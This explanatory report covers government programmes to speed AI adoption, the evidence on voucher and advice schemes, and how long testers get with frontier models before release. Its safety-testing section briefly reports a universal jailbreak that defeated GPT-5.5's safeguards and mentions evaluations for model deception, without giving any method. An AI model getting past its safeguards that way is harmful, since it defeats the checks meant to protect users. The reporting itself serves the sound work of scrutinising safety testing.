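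According to the blueprint, as reported in Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026), Europe, including Britain, produced two notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. It also says that European companies that use AI do so mostly for writing, marketing and administration. Snabe proposes concentrating on industry, where the useful data belong to companies and are not on the public internet. He argued in an interview, summarised in Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*, that industrial applications cost less and are worth more, and that Europe already has the engineers for them. The blueprint also proposes vouchers to help small firms invest, according to Innovation Post's *Industrial AI, il piano dell’UE per rilanciare la competitività*.

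Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial software and would probably benefit from a larger market for it. After complaints from non-governmental organisations, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment. Snabe has suspended several activities while serving as envoy, including a seat on a Google Cloud advisory board.

None of this is EU policy yet. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes the document as a non-binding roadmap, and the Commission will review progress in March 2027. "In months" is realistic for a finished product that a firm can subscribe to, but not for most of what the blueprint covers. ECMWF, despite all its advantages, needed three years to bring AI weather forecasts into regular service.

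### China

AI Plus is China's programme for putting AI into industry, public services and daily life. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of "intelligent terminals", AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The document setting the target does not specify whether these are percentages of people, businesses or something else. If a phone with an AI assistant counts as an intelligent terminal, China could meet the target without much change in its factories.

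On 3 November 2026, officials of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said AI Plus would expand during the 2026 to 2030 plan. *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports that China has built more than 10,000 advanced-level "smart factories", which use AI widely to inspect products, monitor production and find faults. The government will also keep building national pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care. Each base combines computing power, models and data to work on problems that many firms in an industry share, and helps write standards for the solutions.

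China's central government sets the direction, but local governments pay for much of the support. Ministries and provinces turn a national document into their own plans, and cities then offer money from their budgets. Local officials have a strong reason to take part because promotion depends partly on delivering what Beijing has asked for. In July 2025, a month before the State Council published its targets, Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) of vouchers: 600 million for computing power, 300 million for using models and 100 million for training data. A company with a computing voucher rents capacity from a supplier, and the city pays part of the bill.

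This system can produce many trials quickly, and a method that works in one city can spread to others. It also encourages officials to favour whatever is easiest to count. The number of smart factories depends on the criteria for the title, and a city can hand out all its vouchers without any manufacturer changing how it makes its products.

Yang Chao, a researcher at a Chinese State Council think tank, said that the main obstacles to using AI in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, differences between production lines, and high costs, rather than the limits of large AI models. These obstacles make a project that works at one site hard to repeat at the next.

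### The United States and Canada

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* says the bottleneck is "the limited and slow adoption of AI, particularly within large, established organizations". It blames distrust, lack of understanding, complicated regulation and the absence of clear standards for managing risk, and proposes a "try-first" culture as the remedy. The complaint makes more sense if it is about how much large organizations use AI rather than whether they use it, since large American firms are almost twice as likely as small ones to use it. A hospital group, for example, might use AI in its billing office but not on its wards.

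The plan recommends actions for federal agencies and gives no budget for them. The Treasury would issue guidance so that employers can pay for workers' AI training tax-free. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would bring companies and researchers together to write standards for fields such as health care and farming, and to measure how much AI improves productivity on realistic tasks in those fields. The plan proposes a financial market for computing power, similar to a commodities market, so that start-ups could buy it for short periods without signing long contracts with cloud companies. Officials would also encourage small firms to use open-weight models.

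Agencies soon took some steps that needed little new money. In August 2025 the Department of Labor told states they could use existing training funds to teach AI skills, and in September the White House asked businesses which federal rules were holding AI back. The more expensive proposals, such as test sites and automated laboratories, depend on money from Congress or from agencies' existing budgets.

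Canada's June 2026 strategy, AI for All, is meant to guide the next five years of legislation and investment. It puts more weight on the public. Engadget's *Canada Prime Minister Mark Carney announces questionable national AI strategy* lists free entry-level training, access to "trusted AI agents" for every post-secondary student and up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements. The strategy promises businesses a public supercomputer and more Canadian-owned computing and cloud services. It also promises stronger privacy law and an online safety regime, partly because many Canadians distrust AI.

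Engadget objects that Canadians can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for free. If they still don't use AI much, the problem may be the tools and their output, which training would not fix. The objection is weaker for firms, which need more than access to a chatbot. But it applies to any government that assumes low use comes from ignorance, because some people who don't use AI have tried it.

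### Governments as customers

When a government buys AI, it puts it to work in hospitals and tax offices and gives young suppliers an income before private firms are ready to buy. Those firms can then ask an existing customer how well the product works. In Britain's National Health Service, AI helps clinicians analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, about a third of the total. The Treasury credits it with an 11.5 percent rise in suspected lung cancers identified within 24 hours and a fall in the average wait for a follow-up scan from 6.3 to 5.6 days. These figures measure speed and don't show how many of the suspected cases turned out to be cancer.

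A government can buy a finished product or pay a company to develop one. When it pays for development, a department describes a problem, companies compete for contracts to work on it, and the department may become the winner's first customer. Britain opened a broadly similar competition on 31 August 2026, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The October package added £60 million for research and development contracts. Canada's strategy also treats government contracts as a way to help its AI companies grow.

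American policy concentrates on finished products. The Action Plan calls for a "procurement toolbox" that would let any federal agency choose among several models that already meet privacy and data rules, without repeating the same checks. The plan would also require agencies to give frontier language models, with training, to all employees whose work could benefit. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government, acted quickly. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several developers, and announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year.

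At $1, an agency can start without a long budget fight, and the developer gains a large group of regular users. A year later, the agency faces an ordinary price, and it is harder to switch because staff have built their work around the product. Collingridge warned about this kind of entrenchment, although a platform with several competing models makes switching easier.

Governments can also use purchasing to influence suppliers without passing a new law. The Action Plan would limit federal contracts to developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A government could use the same power to require test results or quick reporting of faults, and a supplier that produces this evidence for one large customer can offer it to others at little extra cost.

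### What each government thinks is holding firms back

The American plan attributes slow adoption mainly to attitudes and regulation, while Canada's emphasises trust and basic knowledge. Britain's June package was for firms that want to use AI but lack skills, tools or confidence, and its October package focused more on security and reliance on foreign technology. The European blueprint identifies slow adoption as a problem, along with Europe's shortage of computing power, models and investment. Yang's account of Chinese factories deals most directly with conditions on the factory floor.

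It is also closest to what American plant managers reported in the 2021 survey, where cost ranked first and hardly anyone blamed regulation. That survey covered only manufacturing and predates ChatGPT. A hospital or a bank might well rank regulation much higher, so the American diagnosis could be right for the sectors the plan singles out but wrong for manufacturing.

Europe and Britain also want firms to depend less on foreign suppliers. This can slow adoption, because the quickest way for a European manufacturer to adopt AI is often to subscribe to an American model. Von der Leyen argues that a country which relies on foreign AI puts its progress "at the mercy of others", who may later restrict access or raise the price. Snabe's blueprint offers a partial solution, a software layer that lets companies control the models and agents they use and replace any of them. A firm could then start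 with an American model and switch to a European one if one becomes good enough.

### Money for testing

Most of the programmes mention testing, but few give it a separate budget. The clearest exception is the £120 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new AI systems for dangerous abilities and develops technical standards. The same package gives a quarter of that amount to local adoption partnerships. But the institute studies frontier models in general, so the brake maker still has to test its own inspection system.

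Governments usually support firms' own testing as part of a larger scheme. BridgeAI's £100 million covers assurance along with skills and advice, and the £60 million for research and development contracts covers "AI security, assurance and safe adoption" as well as health and care. Neither announcement gives a separate figure for assurance. The amount matters because ministers will probably judge an adoption scheme by how many firms it helps to start using AI, so a firm that tested a product carefully and decided not to buy it would count against the scheme.

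In the United States, the Action Plan recommends secure test sites where researchers can try AI systems in realistic conditions, and NIST guidelines for evaluating those systems, but again doesn't specify any funding. Snabe's blueprint asks for certification of AI models. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists certification as one of four "enablers" of faster progress, along with simpler rules, data sharing and finance. A certificate could save each buyer from repeating the same tests, but only if the certifier has examined the buyer's intended use.

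The EU's planned medical screening centres come closest to combining the two jobs. They will introduce AI tools for detecting cancer and heart disease, check how well each tool performs locally, and produce evidence that other hospitals can use. A separate network of experts will write guidance on how to test tools in clinical practice and monitor them after deployment. The Apply AI Strategy has no equivalent for factories, although its acceleration pipelines could include one. A brake maker could then send in a few thousand of its own castings, some with known cracks, and see how many of the cracked ones an AI inspection system caught before paying for it.

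## Which public measures have been shown to speed adoption?

An agency that gives firms grants for AI can count how many recipients adopted it, but some of them would have done so anyway. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public measure. Suppose 100 firms take a grant of £10,000 each and 60 of them adopt AI, while 45 of 100 similar firms adopt it without a grant. The grant caused 15 adoptions. Since the scheme cost £1 million, each of those 15 cost about £67,000, four times the cost per adoption if the agency counted all 60.

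Comparing grant recipients with "similar" firms can overstate a grant's effect, because firms that apply for an AI grant are probably keener on AI than other firms of the same size in the same industry. If 55 of the 100 recipients would have adopted AI anyway, the grant caused only five adoptions, at £200,000 each, but the comparison would not show this. A lottery among applicants avoids the problem, because the losers are on average as keen as the winners. A few governments have run such lotteries, though mostly for research and business advice.

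### Vouchers by lottery

In September 2004, 1,044 small Dutch firms applied for 100 vouchers, each worth €7,500 of research at a university or other public institute. The government drew the winners by lot. *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006) draws on interviews with 313 of the applicants. In the last three months of 2004, 62 of the 71 winners interviewed commissioned research, compared with 20 of the 242 losers.

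Of the firms with a voucher, 87 percent commissioned research, compared with 8 percent of those without one. Out of every ten vouchers, about eight paid for research that would not otherwise have happened in those months, one paid for research the firm would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused. The government paid only for vouchers that firms used, so each extra project cost it at most about €8,300, plus administration. However, high uptake doesn't show that the research was useful, because firms have little reason to refuse free research, and the interviews took place too early to tell.

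The Creative Credits trial in Manchester in 2009 and 2010 gave a very similar result. *An experimental approach to industrial policy evaluation* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) describes a lottery for 150 vouchers among 672 small firms. Each voucher put £4,000 towards a project with a creative business, usually a better website or new marketing material, and the winner had to add at least £1,000. Of the winners, 96 percent went ahead with their project, compared with 12 percent of the losers who answered the first survey.

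When the researchers interviewed winners, however, only a minority said their projects would never have happened without the money. Others said it had let them start sooner, including one that had planned to save up and begin later in the year. These answers are consistent with the large gap between winners and losers because the trial counted only projects that began within about five months. Additionality can therefore be high over five months and much lower over two years. A government that wants speed may be willing to pay for an earlier start, but it should value the months gained rather than the whole project.

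### Whether the gains last

Six months after the Manchester projects ended, winners were more likely than losers to be introducing new products and processes, and their sales seemed to be growing faster. After twelve months the researchers found no significant difference in either. Winners were also no more likely to plan further innovation. A recession was under way, and some firms told interviewers they had turned to winning contracts and keeping their banks happy. Only about half of the losers who answered the first survey also answered the last one, which would have made a small lasting effect harder to detect.

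The effects of the Dutch vouchers also seemed to fade at first. Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen (2007) found some improvement in winners' production processes but none in their products, and winners did not work with public institutes more often over the next year and a half. Half of the 2004 winners did not respond to the study's survey. *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers* (Roelandt and van der Wiel, 2020) used better data, following applicants from the 2004 and 2005 lotteries through official records until 2016. Winners had a 4 percent higher survival rate than losers, spent 12 percent more hours on research and development, and employed 12 percent more people.

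Both Dutch findings could be right, since a firm might follow its first project with its own research and never return to the university. Roelandt and van der Wiel worked for the economics ministry, which had introduced the vouchers, but the lottery left them less room than usual to choose a flattering comparison. They found no significant effect on productivity overall. They found a significant effect among winners that went on to do regular research, but this is weaker evidence because those firms chose to continue and may have been better run from the start.

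A larger British lottery has not settled the question. Innovation Growth Lab's *Seeds and saplings* (2026) followed 1,463 firms that had applied for innovation vouchers from Innovate UK, the national innovation agency. Over five years, winners had £114,000 more turnover than losers and created 5.9 more jobs, but neither difference was statistically significant. The firms' results varied so widely, from closure to very rapid growth, that the study could have detected only a very large effect. Winners also received £55,500 more in later funding from Innovate UK, a statistically significant difference. The voucher may have helped them develop better projects or learn how to apply for public money.

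### How much the comparison group matters

Most schemes don't use a lottery, so evaluators usually compare participants with non-participants of similar size, industry and past growth, a method called matching. In the British voucher study, matching participants with other small firms gave a turnover difference of £478,000 over five years, about four times the difference between lottery winners and losers. Most of the £478,000 probably reflects differences between firms that apply for innovation vouchers and firms that don't.

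Britain's Growth Vouchers Programme offers a direct test of matching because it was a randomised trial. It offered 15,207 firms, chosen at random, half the cost of business advice, up to £2,000. When Nunez Chaim, Overman and Riom (2024) replaced the random control group with matched firms in *Does subsidising business advice improve firm performance?*, the estimated effects on turnover and jobs became much too large, and the error grew over time. An evaluator relying on matching could therefore mistake a temporary gain for a lasting one.

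In the randomised comparison, using a voucher raised turnover by 8.2 percent for one year and had no effect on employment. What Works Growth's *Lessons for business support schemes from a large RCT in the UK* adds that the gain appeared only among firms that chose advice on sales and marketing. Most of the firms that used a voucher served local customers, so much of the extra turnover probably came from their competitors. The same could happen with AI subsidies, because American firms use AI most for sales and marketing.

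### Advice and grants for manufacturers

The closest British precedent for helping a brake maker adopt AI is Made Smarter Adoption, which gave small manufacturers advice, a plan for introducing digital technology, management training and matched grants of up to £20,000. The technologies included robots, 3D printing and planning software. *Made Smarter Adoption Programme Final Impact Evaluation* (Barrett, 2025) found that 78 percent of participants adopted a new digital technology afterwards. But most thought they would have taken on a digital project without the programme, and about half said they would have done it more slowly.

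An earlier evaluation of the pilot matched participants with other manufacturers and credited the programme with raising turnover by 6.5 percent and jobs by 3.9 percent. But participants had been growing faster than the matched firms before they joined. Barrett made two better comparisons, one with firms that had contacted the programme but gone no further and one with firms that joined later. Neither showed a significant effect on turnover or employment. Value added per worker appeared to rise by more than 30 percent after three years, but Barrett considered a gain that large unrealistic.

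The programme probably helped firms prepare for new technology, though by less than the full rise in their scores. On a nine-level scale of digital readiness, participants rated themselves 3.5 before and 4.1 afterwards. Firms that dropped out early went from 3.3 to 3.7 without the help, so at most about 0.2 of the participants' 0.6-point gain came from the programme. Firms with little digital experience found the programme most useful. The grant made little difference to expensive projects, since £20,000 is only 5 percent of the £400,000 that one participant expected to spend on a planning system.

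American evidence on factory advice goes back further but has the same weakness. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership is a national network of centres that advise smaller manufacturers. Ordowich, Cheney and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the Impact of MEP Services on Establishment Performance*, linked its client records to census data for 1997 to 2002 and found mixed and inconclusive results for labour productivity. For 2002 to 2007, Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension Services on Establishment Performance*, found gains in productivity and sales per worker, and clients were also more likely to survive. These gains did not appear for every plant size, industry or type of service. The advice may have improved between the two periods, but manufacturing was also in a downturn during the first, and plants were not chosen at random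 to get help in either.

### Getting firms to start

A measure can't have much effect if few firms use it. Britain's £296 million Help to Grow: Digital scheme offered small firms vouchers for half the price of approved software, up to £5,000, and aimed to reach 100,000 firms over about three and a half years. According to RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023), the government issued 1,377 vouchers in the first year, firms redeemed 830 of them, and the scheme closed early.

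Many small firms had not heard of the scheme, and others found too little choice of software. A large share of those that took part already knew what they wanted to buy, although the scheme was meant for firms that didn't. In a survey, 75 percent said they would not have bought the software without the voucher. But only 106 firms responded, 9 percent of those asked, and people who have just received a discount may overstate how much they needed it. Low use was also a problem for Growth Vouchers, as firms used only one in three of those they were given.

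Britain also tried testing many small ideas before paying for a large one. Its Business Basics Programme funded 32 projects to help small firms adopt existing technology and better management practices. Phipps and Fuller (2024), in *Unpicking the Productivity Puzzle*, report that 17 of them were designed as randomised trials and eight of those were completed successfully. Five of the eight found some benefit. Four of the eight dealt with technology:

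| What firms received | What the control group received | Result, with 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven online workshops for family firms, 42 hours in all | Online materials to study alone | Intention to adopt digital technology rose 0.5 points on a 4-point scale (0.2 to 0.8) |
| Two online workshops for manufacturers | Online materials to study alone | 12 percentage points more firms finished the programme (−1 to 31) |
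| A webinar on digital accounting and payments | Written information | No clear change in steps towards adoption: −1.0 on a 28-point scale (−4.4 to 2.3) |
| Emails urging firms to test software they had signed up for | No further contact | No effect; only two firms did enough testing to count |

The long workshops did best, but they combined a skilled organiser with the chance to talk to other owners, so the trial can't show which mattered. It also measured what firms intended to do. Each project had only 12 to 18 months for everything from planning to evaluation, which was too short to find out whether firms acted on their intentions.

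The accounting project failed, but its findings are still useful. At the start, most firms said their problem was that they didn't know about the technology. Once they had learned about it, they worried instead about its cost and their lack of skills. This counts against the contagion model of diffusion, in which firms adopt a technology mainly because they learn about it. Phipps and Fuller conclude that a single intervention will get few firms all the way to adoption, and that sustained and varied help may do more.

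### Management help

The strongest evidence that outside help can change a factory comes from weaving firms near Mumbai. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave 11 firms five months of free help from management consultants, while six others got only a one-month diagnosis. The consultants introduced routines such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. The plants also used computers more, because the new routines produced records that someone had to analyse.

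Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back to the plants in 2017, about nine years after the experiment began. They report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still clearly ahead of the control plants. Plants often dropped practices because a manager had left or the directors had no time. The practices had hardly spread to other firms in the study.

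Seventeen firms in one industry is a small sample, and many European or American factories already keep the records that the weavers lacked. The result is still relevant to AI because an inspection system is easier to introduce in a plant that already records its defects. McElheran and colleagues attributed part of the productivity loss at older American plants that adopted AI to the plants abandoning practices of this kind. Paying for several months of practical help in a brake factory might therefore do more than paying for the cameras, though no trial has compared the two.

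### Grants and ownership rules for new inventions

Other measures act earlier, before research has become a product. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied US Department of Energy grants to small technology firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, so Howell could compare firms just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the money. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 to 19 percent and increased its revenue and patents. A second grant, of about $1 million, had little effect.

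Howell thinks the first grant worked because it paid for a prototype, which let the firm show investors that its technology worked. A start-up that builds inspection software could similarly use a small grant to run a trial on one production line. But energy start-ups often struggle to raise money, and the effect was largest for firms that were short of it. Investors are now eager to fund AI companies, so the same grant would probably make less difference in AI, except perhaps for uses that interest investors less, such as checking castings.

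A rule meant to encourage the transfer of research to industry can do the opposite, as one did in Norway. University researchers there owned their inventions until 2003, when a reform gave ownership to the universities in the hope that they would bring more research to market. About two-thirds of the income then went to the university and one-third to the researcher. *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* (Hvide and Jones, 2018) compared university researchers with other Norwegians before and after the change and found that the researchers' rates of starting companies and of patenting both fell by about half.

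The likely reason is that an early invention needs its inventor's effort, and the reform took away most of the reward for that effort. This should also apply to an AI method from a university laboratory that needs months of work before a factory can use it. It matters less for frontier models, which come mostly from companies that own what their staff invent, and for methods that researchers publish with their code, which anyone can use without a licence.

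### Evidence from AI itself

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether an AI mentor could do some of a business consultant's work. They gave a random half of 640 small business owners in Kenya a mentor built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that answered questions through WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide. On average, the AI mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start did about 15 percent better with it, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

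Both groups used the mentor, so a survey of adoption would have counted both as successes. The weaker owners tended to ask about harder problems, where general advice was less likely to help and acting on it could be costly. Newer models may give better answers, and results from small businesses such as a Nairobi bakery may not apply to a brake factory. But owners will still need to judge which advice to follow, and the result is a reason for caution about replacing human advisers in struggling firms with free AI tools to save money.

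China has tried measures on a much larger scale. Since 2019 the central government has named nearly twenty places as AI pilot zones, and Chinese economists have compared firms there with firms elsewhere, before and after the zones were named. Many of these studies report more innovation or higher productivity in the zones. The main weakness of these studies is that the government chose cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, which were already ahead in AI.

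Comparing pilot cities with other cities can overstate a policy's effect if the pilot cities were already further along the S-curve of adoption. Suppose the share of firms using AI rises from 10 to 25 percent in the pilot cities and from 5 to 12 percent elsewhere. The usual method subtracts the second rise from the first and attributes the difference of eight percentage points to the policy. But the share grew to about two and a half times its starting level in both groups, which might have happened without any policy. The pilot cities also received other subsidies in the same years. Some of the studies measure AI use by counting words in companies' annual reports, and companies in pilot zones have good reason to mention AI even if they use little of it.

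The speed of adoption makes any AI scheme hard to evaluate. Without a control group, evaluators could credit a scheme with growth that would have happened anyway. Fast adoption also reduces the number of extra adoptions a scheme causes. If 55 of the 100 firms in the grant example would adopt AI unaided by next year instead of 45, and 60 would still adopt with grants, the same £1 million will cause five adoptions instead of 15. Vouchers for a first chatbot subscription are especially likely to go to firms that would have adopted AI anyway. Help with uses that few firms attempt alone, such as AI on the production line, carries less of this risk, but it needs scarcer advisers. Some firms in Made Smarter had trouble finding specialist help with AI.

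### Quality and safety

Few of these studies measured whether firms did better work after the public help. In the Indian experiment, the weavers' own records showed that defects in their cloth fell. In Barrett's survey, 53 percent of the firms that had adopted new technology reported fewer defects and errors, but this was the firms' own opinion, and the survey had no comparable figure for firms without the programme. The Dutch researchers asked winners whether they were satisfied with the research they had bought. Nearly all were, although about a third were unhappy with its quality for the price.

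None of the studies measured accidents or harm to customers. If a brake maker used a grant to install an inspection system that misses cracks, that would count as a successful adoption. An agency that gives out AI grants by lottery could ask winners and losers for their rates of returned parts and customer complaints. This could reveal common faults within a year, but a study that ends after 18 months would still miss a crack that takes three years to cause a brake failure.

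## Does faster release leave less time for safety testing?

The British government's testers had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, before Anthropic released it. Other outside testers have often had about a week with a new model. It is hard to tell whether faster release has shortened these periods, because developers often don't publish how long testers had, and the best-known reports of shrinking test times rely on unnamed sources.

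### Who tests a model, and how

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes two stages. The developer first tests what the model can do, such as breaking into a company's network. It then checks whether safeguards such as refusals and filters would keep users from getting the model's help with such tasks. Outside testers may take part in either stage, but the developer decides when and how much.

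Safety test results sometimes change how a model is released. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had grown so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In August OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level before release.

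Many tests now give the model a task instead of a question. Testers might put it in a simulated company network with tools and a budget of tokens, then see how far it gets. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was only a lower limit on what the model could do.

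Among the outside evaluators, METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a second version that OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

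Most outside evaluators can only send a model requests and read its replies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that such testing misses some dangerous abilities. Testers who can also train the model further, or look at its internal calculations, can bring out behaviour that safety training has hidden. Developers have a reason to refuse this access, because it could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model.

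Even limited testing finds faults. The UK institute's experts found a single method of getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards, known as a "universal jailbreak", that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. According to NIST (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their security in 2025 after joint American and British testing.

### Government testers

On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. All of the agreements are voluntary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on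 models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see abilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing after release and in classified facilities.

An executive order of 2 June went further, asking developers to give the government up to 30 days with any "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other trusted partners. A model is covered if it passes a classified threshold for hacking ability. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

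The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out almost the same period, with at least 20 business days, or four weeks, listed as appropriate for most evaluations. But this is a minimum, while the American order sets a maximum, so an American review that took two days would comply.

Outsiders can't easily check how long the reviews take. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), so it excludes open-weight models, which can't be recalled after release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both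 sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors, but concedes that this would take extra time.

*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes Britain's AI Security Institute as "far larger and more powerful" than its American counterpart. But nearly all the models the institute wants to test are American, and it depends on voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving access to any organisation outside the United States. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

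According to reports later that month, the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes this claim to two people who spoke anonymously to Politico. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If British testers have to wait for an American review and the release date stays the same, they will have less time to test a model, even if it spends longer in testing overall.

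### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for safety checks that had once taken months. Its sources were eight unnamed people familiar with the testing. OpenAI responded that it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating tests.

In July 2026, unnamed testers made a similar complaint about the industry in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on requests, so they couldn't make up for the lost time by running more tests at once.

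Testers have an interest in asking for more time and good reason to stay anonymous. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this is why the tests are short and access is limited.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles published figures on testing times from developers' and evaluators' reports. Miclchen collected the figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. The fairest comparison is between figures for the same tester and developer over time.

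| Tester and developer | Model and release date | Time for testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, testing for OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days |
| | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days |
| | o3, April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| | GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 weeks |
| UK institute, testing for Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Up to 7 days |
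| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days |
| | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose in 2025 and then fell somewhat, while the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models was short throughout and shortest at the end. Every period in the table is shorter than the EU's four weeks. The newest figure in the collection is from April 2026, when SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, so the collection can't be used to check what testers told Axios in July.

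Testing apparently used to last longer. Outside testers began work on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its release in 2024. But they were testing unfinished versions while training continued, and OpenAI did not say how long any one tester had access. Part of the change since then may therefore be a move from testing during development to testing at the end.

Anthropic has acknowledged the pressure, saying the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround". For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its June 2026 models, it said the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Quartz (2026). The testing could still have been short, since fifty people working full time would log 2,000 hours in a week.

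Adding testers can't always make up for a shorter testing period. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but have little time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

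New tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

A new test can also go out of date almost at once. In December 2026 the UK institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The institute had expected to use its most advanced hacking test for several months, but the model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes using $50 of tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

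The time between releases matters, as does the length of each test. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A small group of evaluators has to test each of these models and those of every other developer, and build harder tests between releases.

Longer tests also have drawbacks. A developer's staff must supervise the testers for longer, the release may be delayed, and the model may change so much in four weeks that the results describe a version nobody will use. Some people also object to delay in principle. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). David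 Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, responded that the country had chosen to win a global race through innovation and would depart from that strategy "at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

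(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

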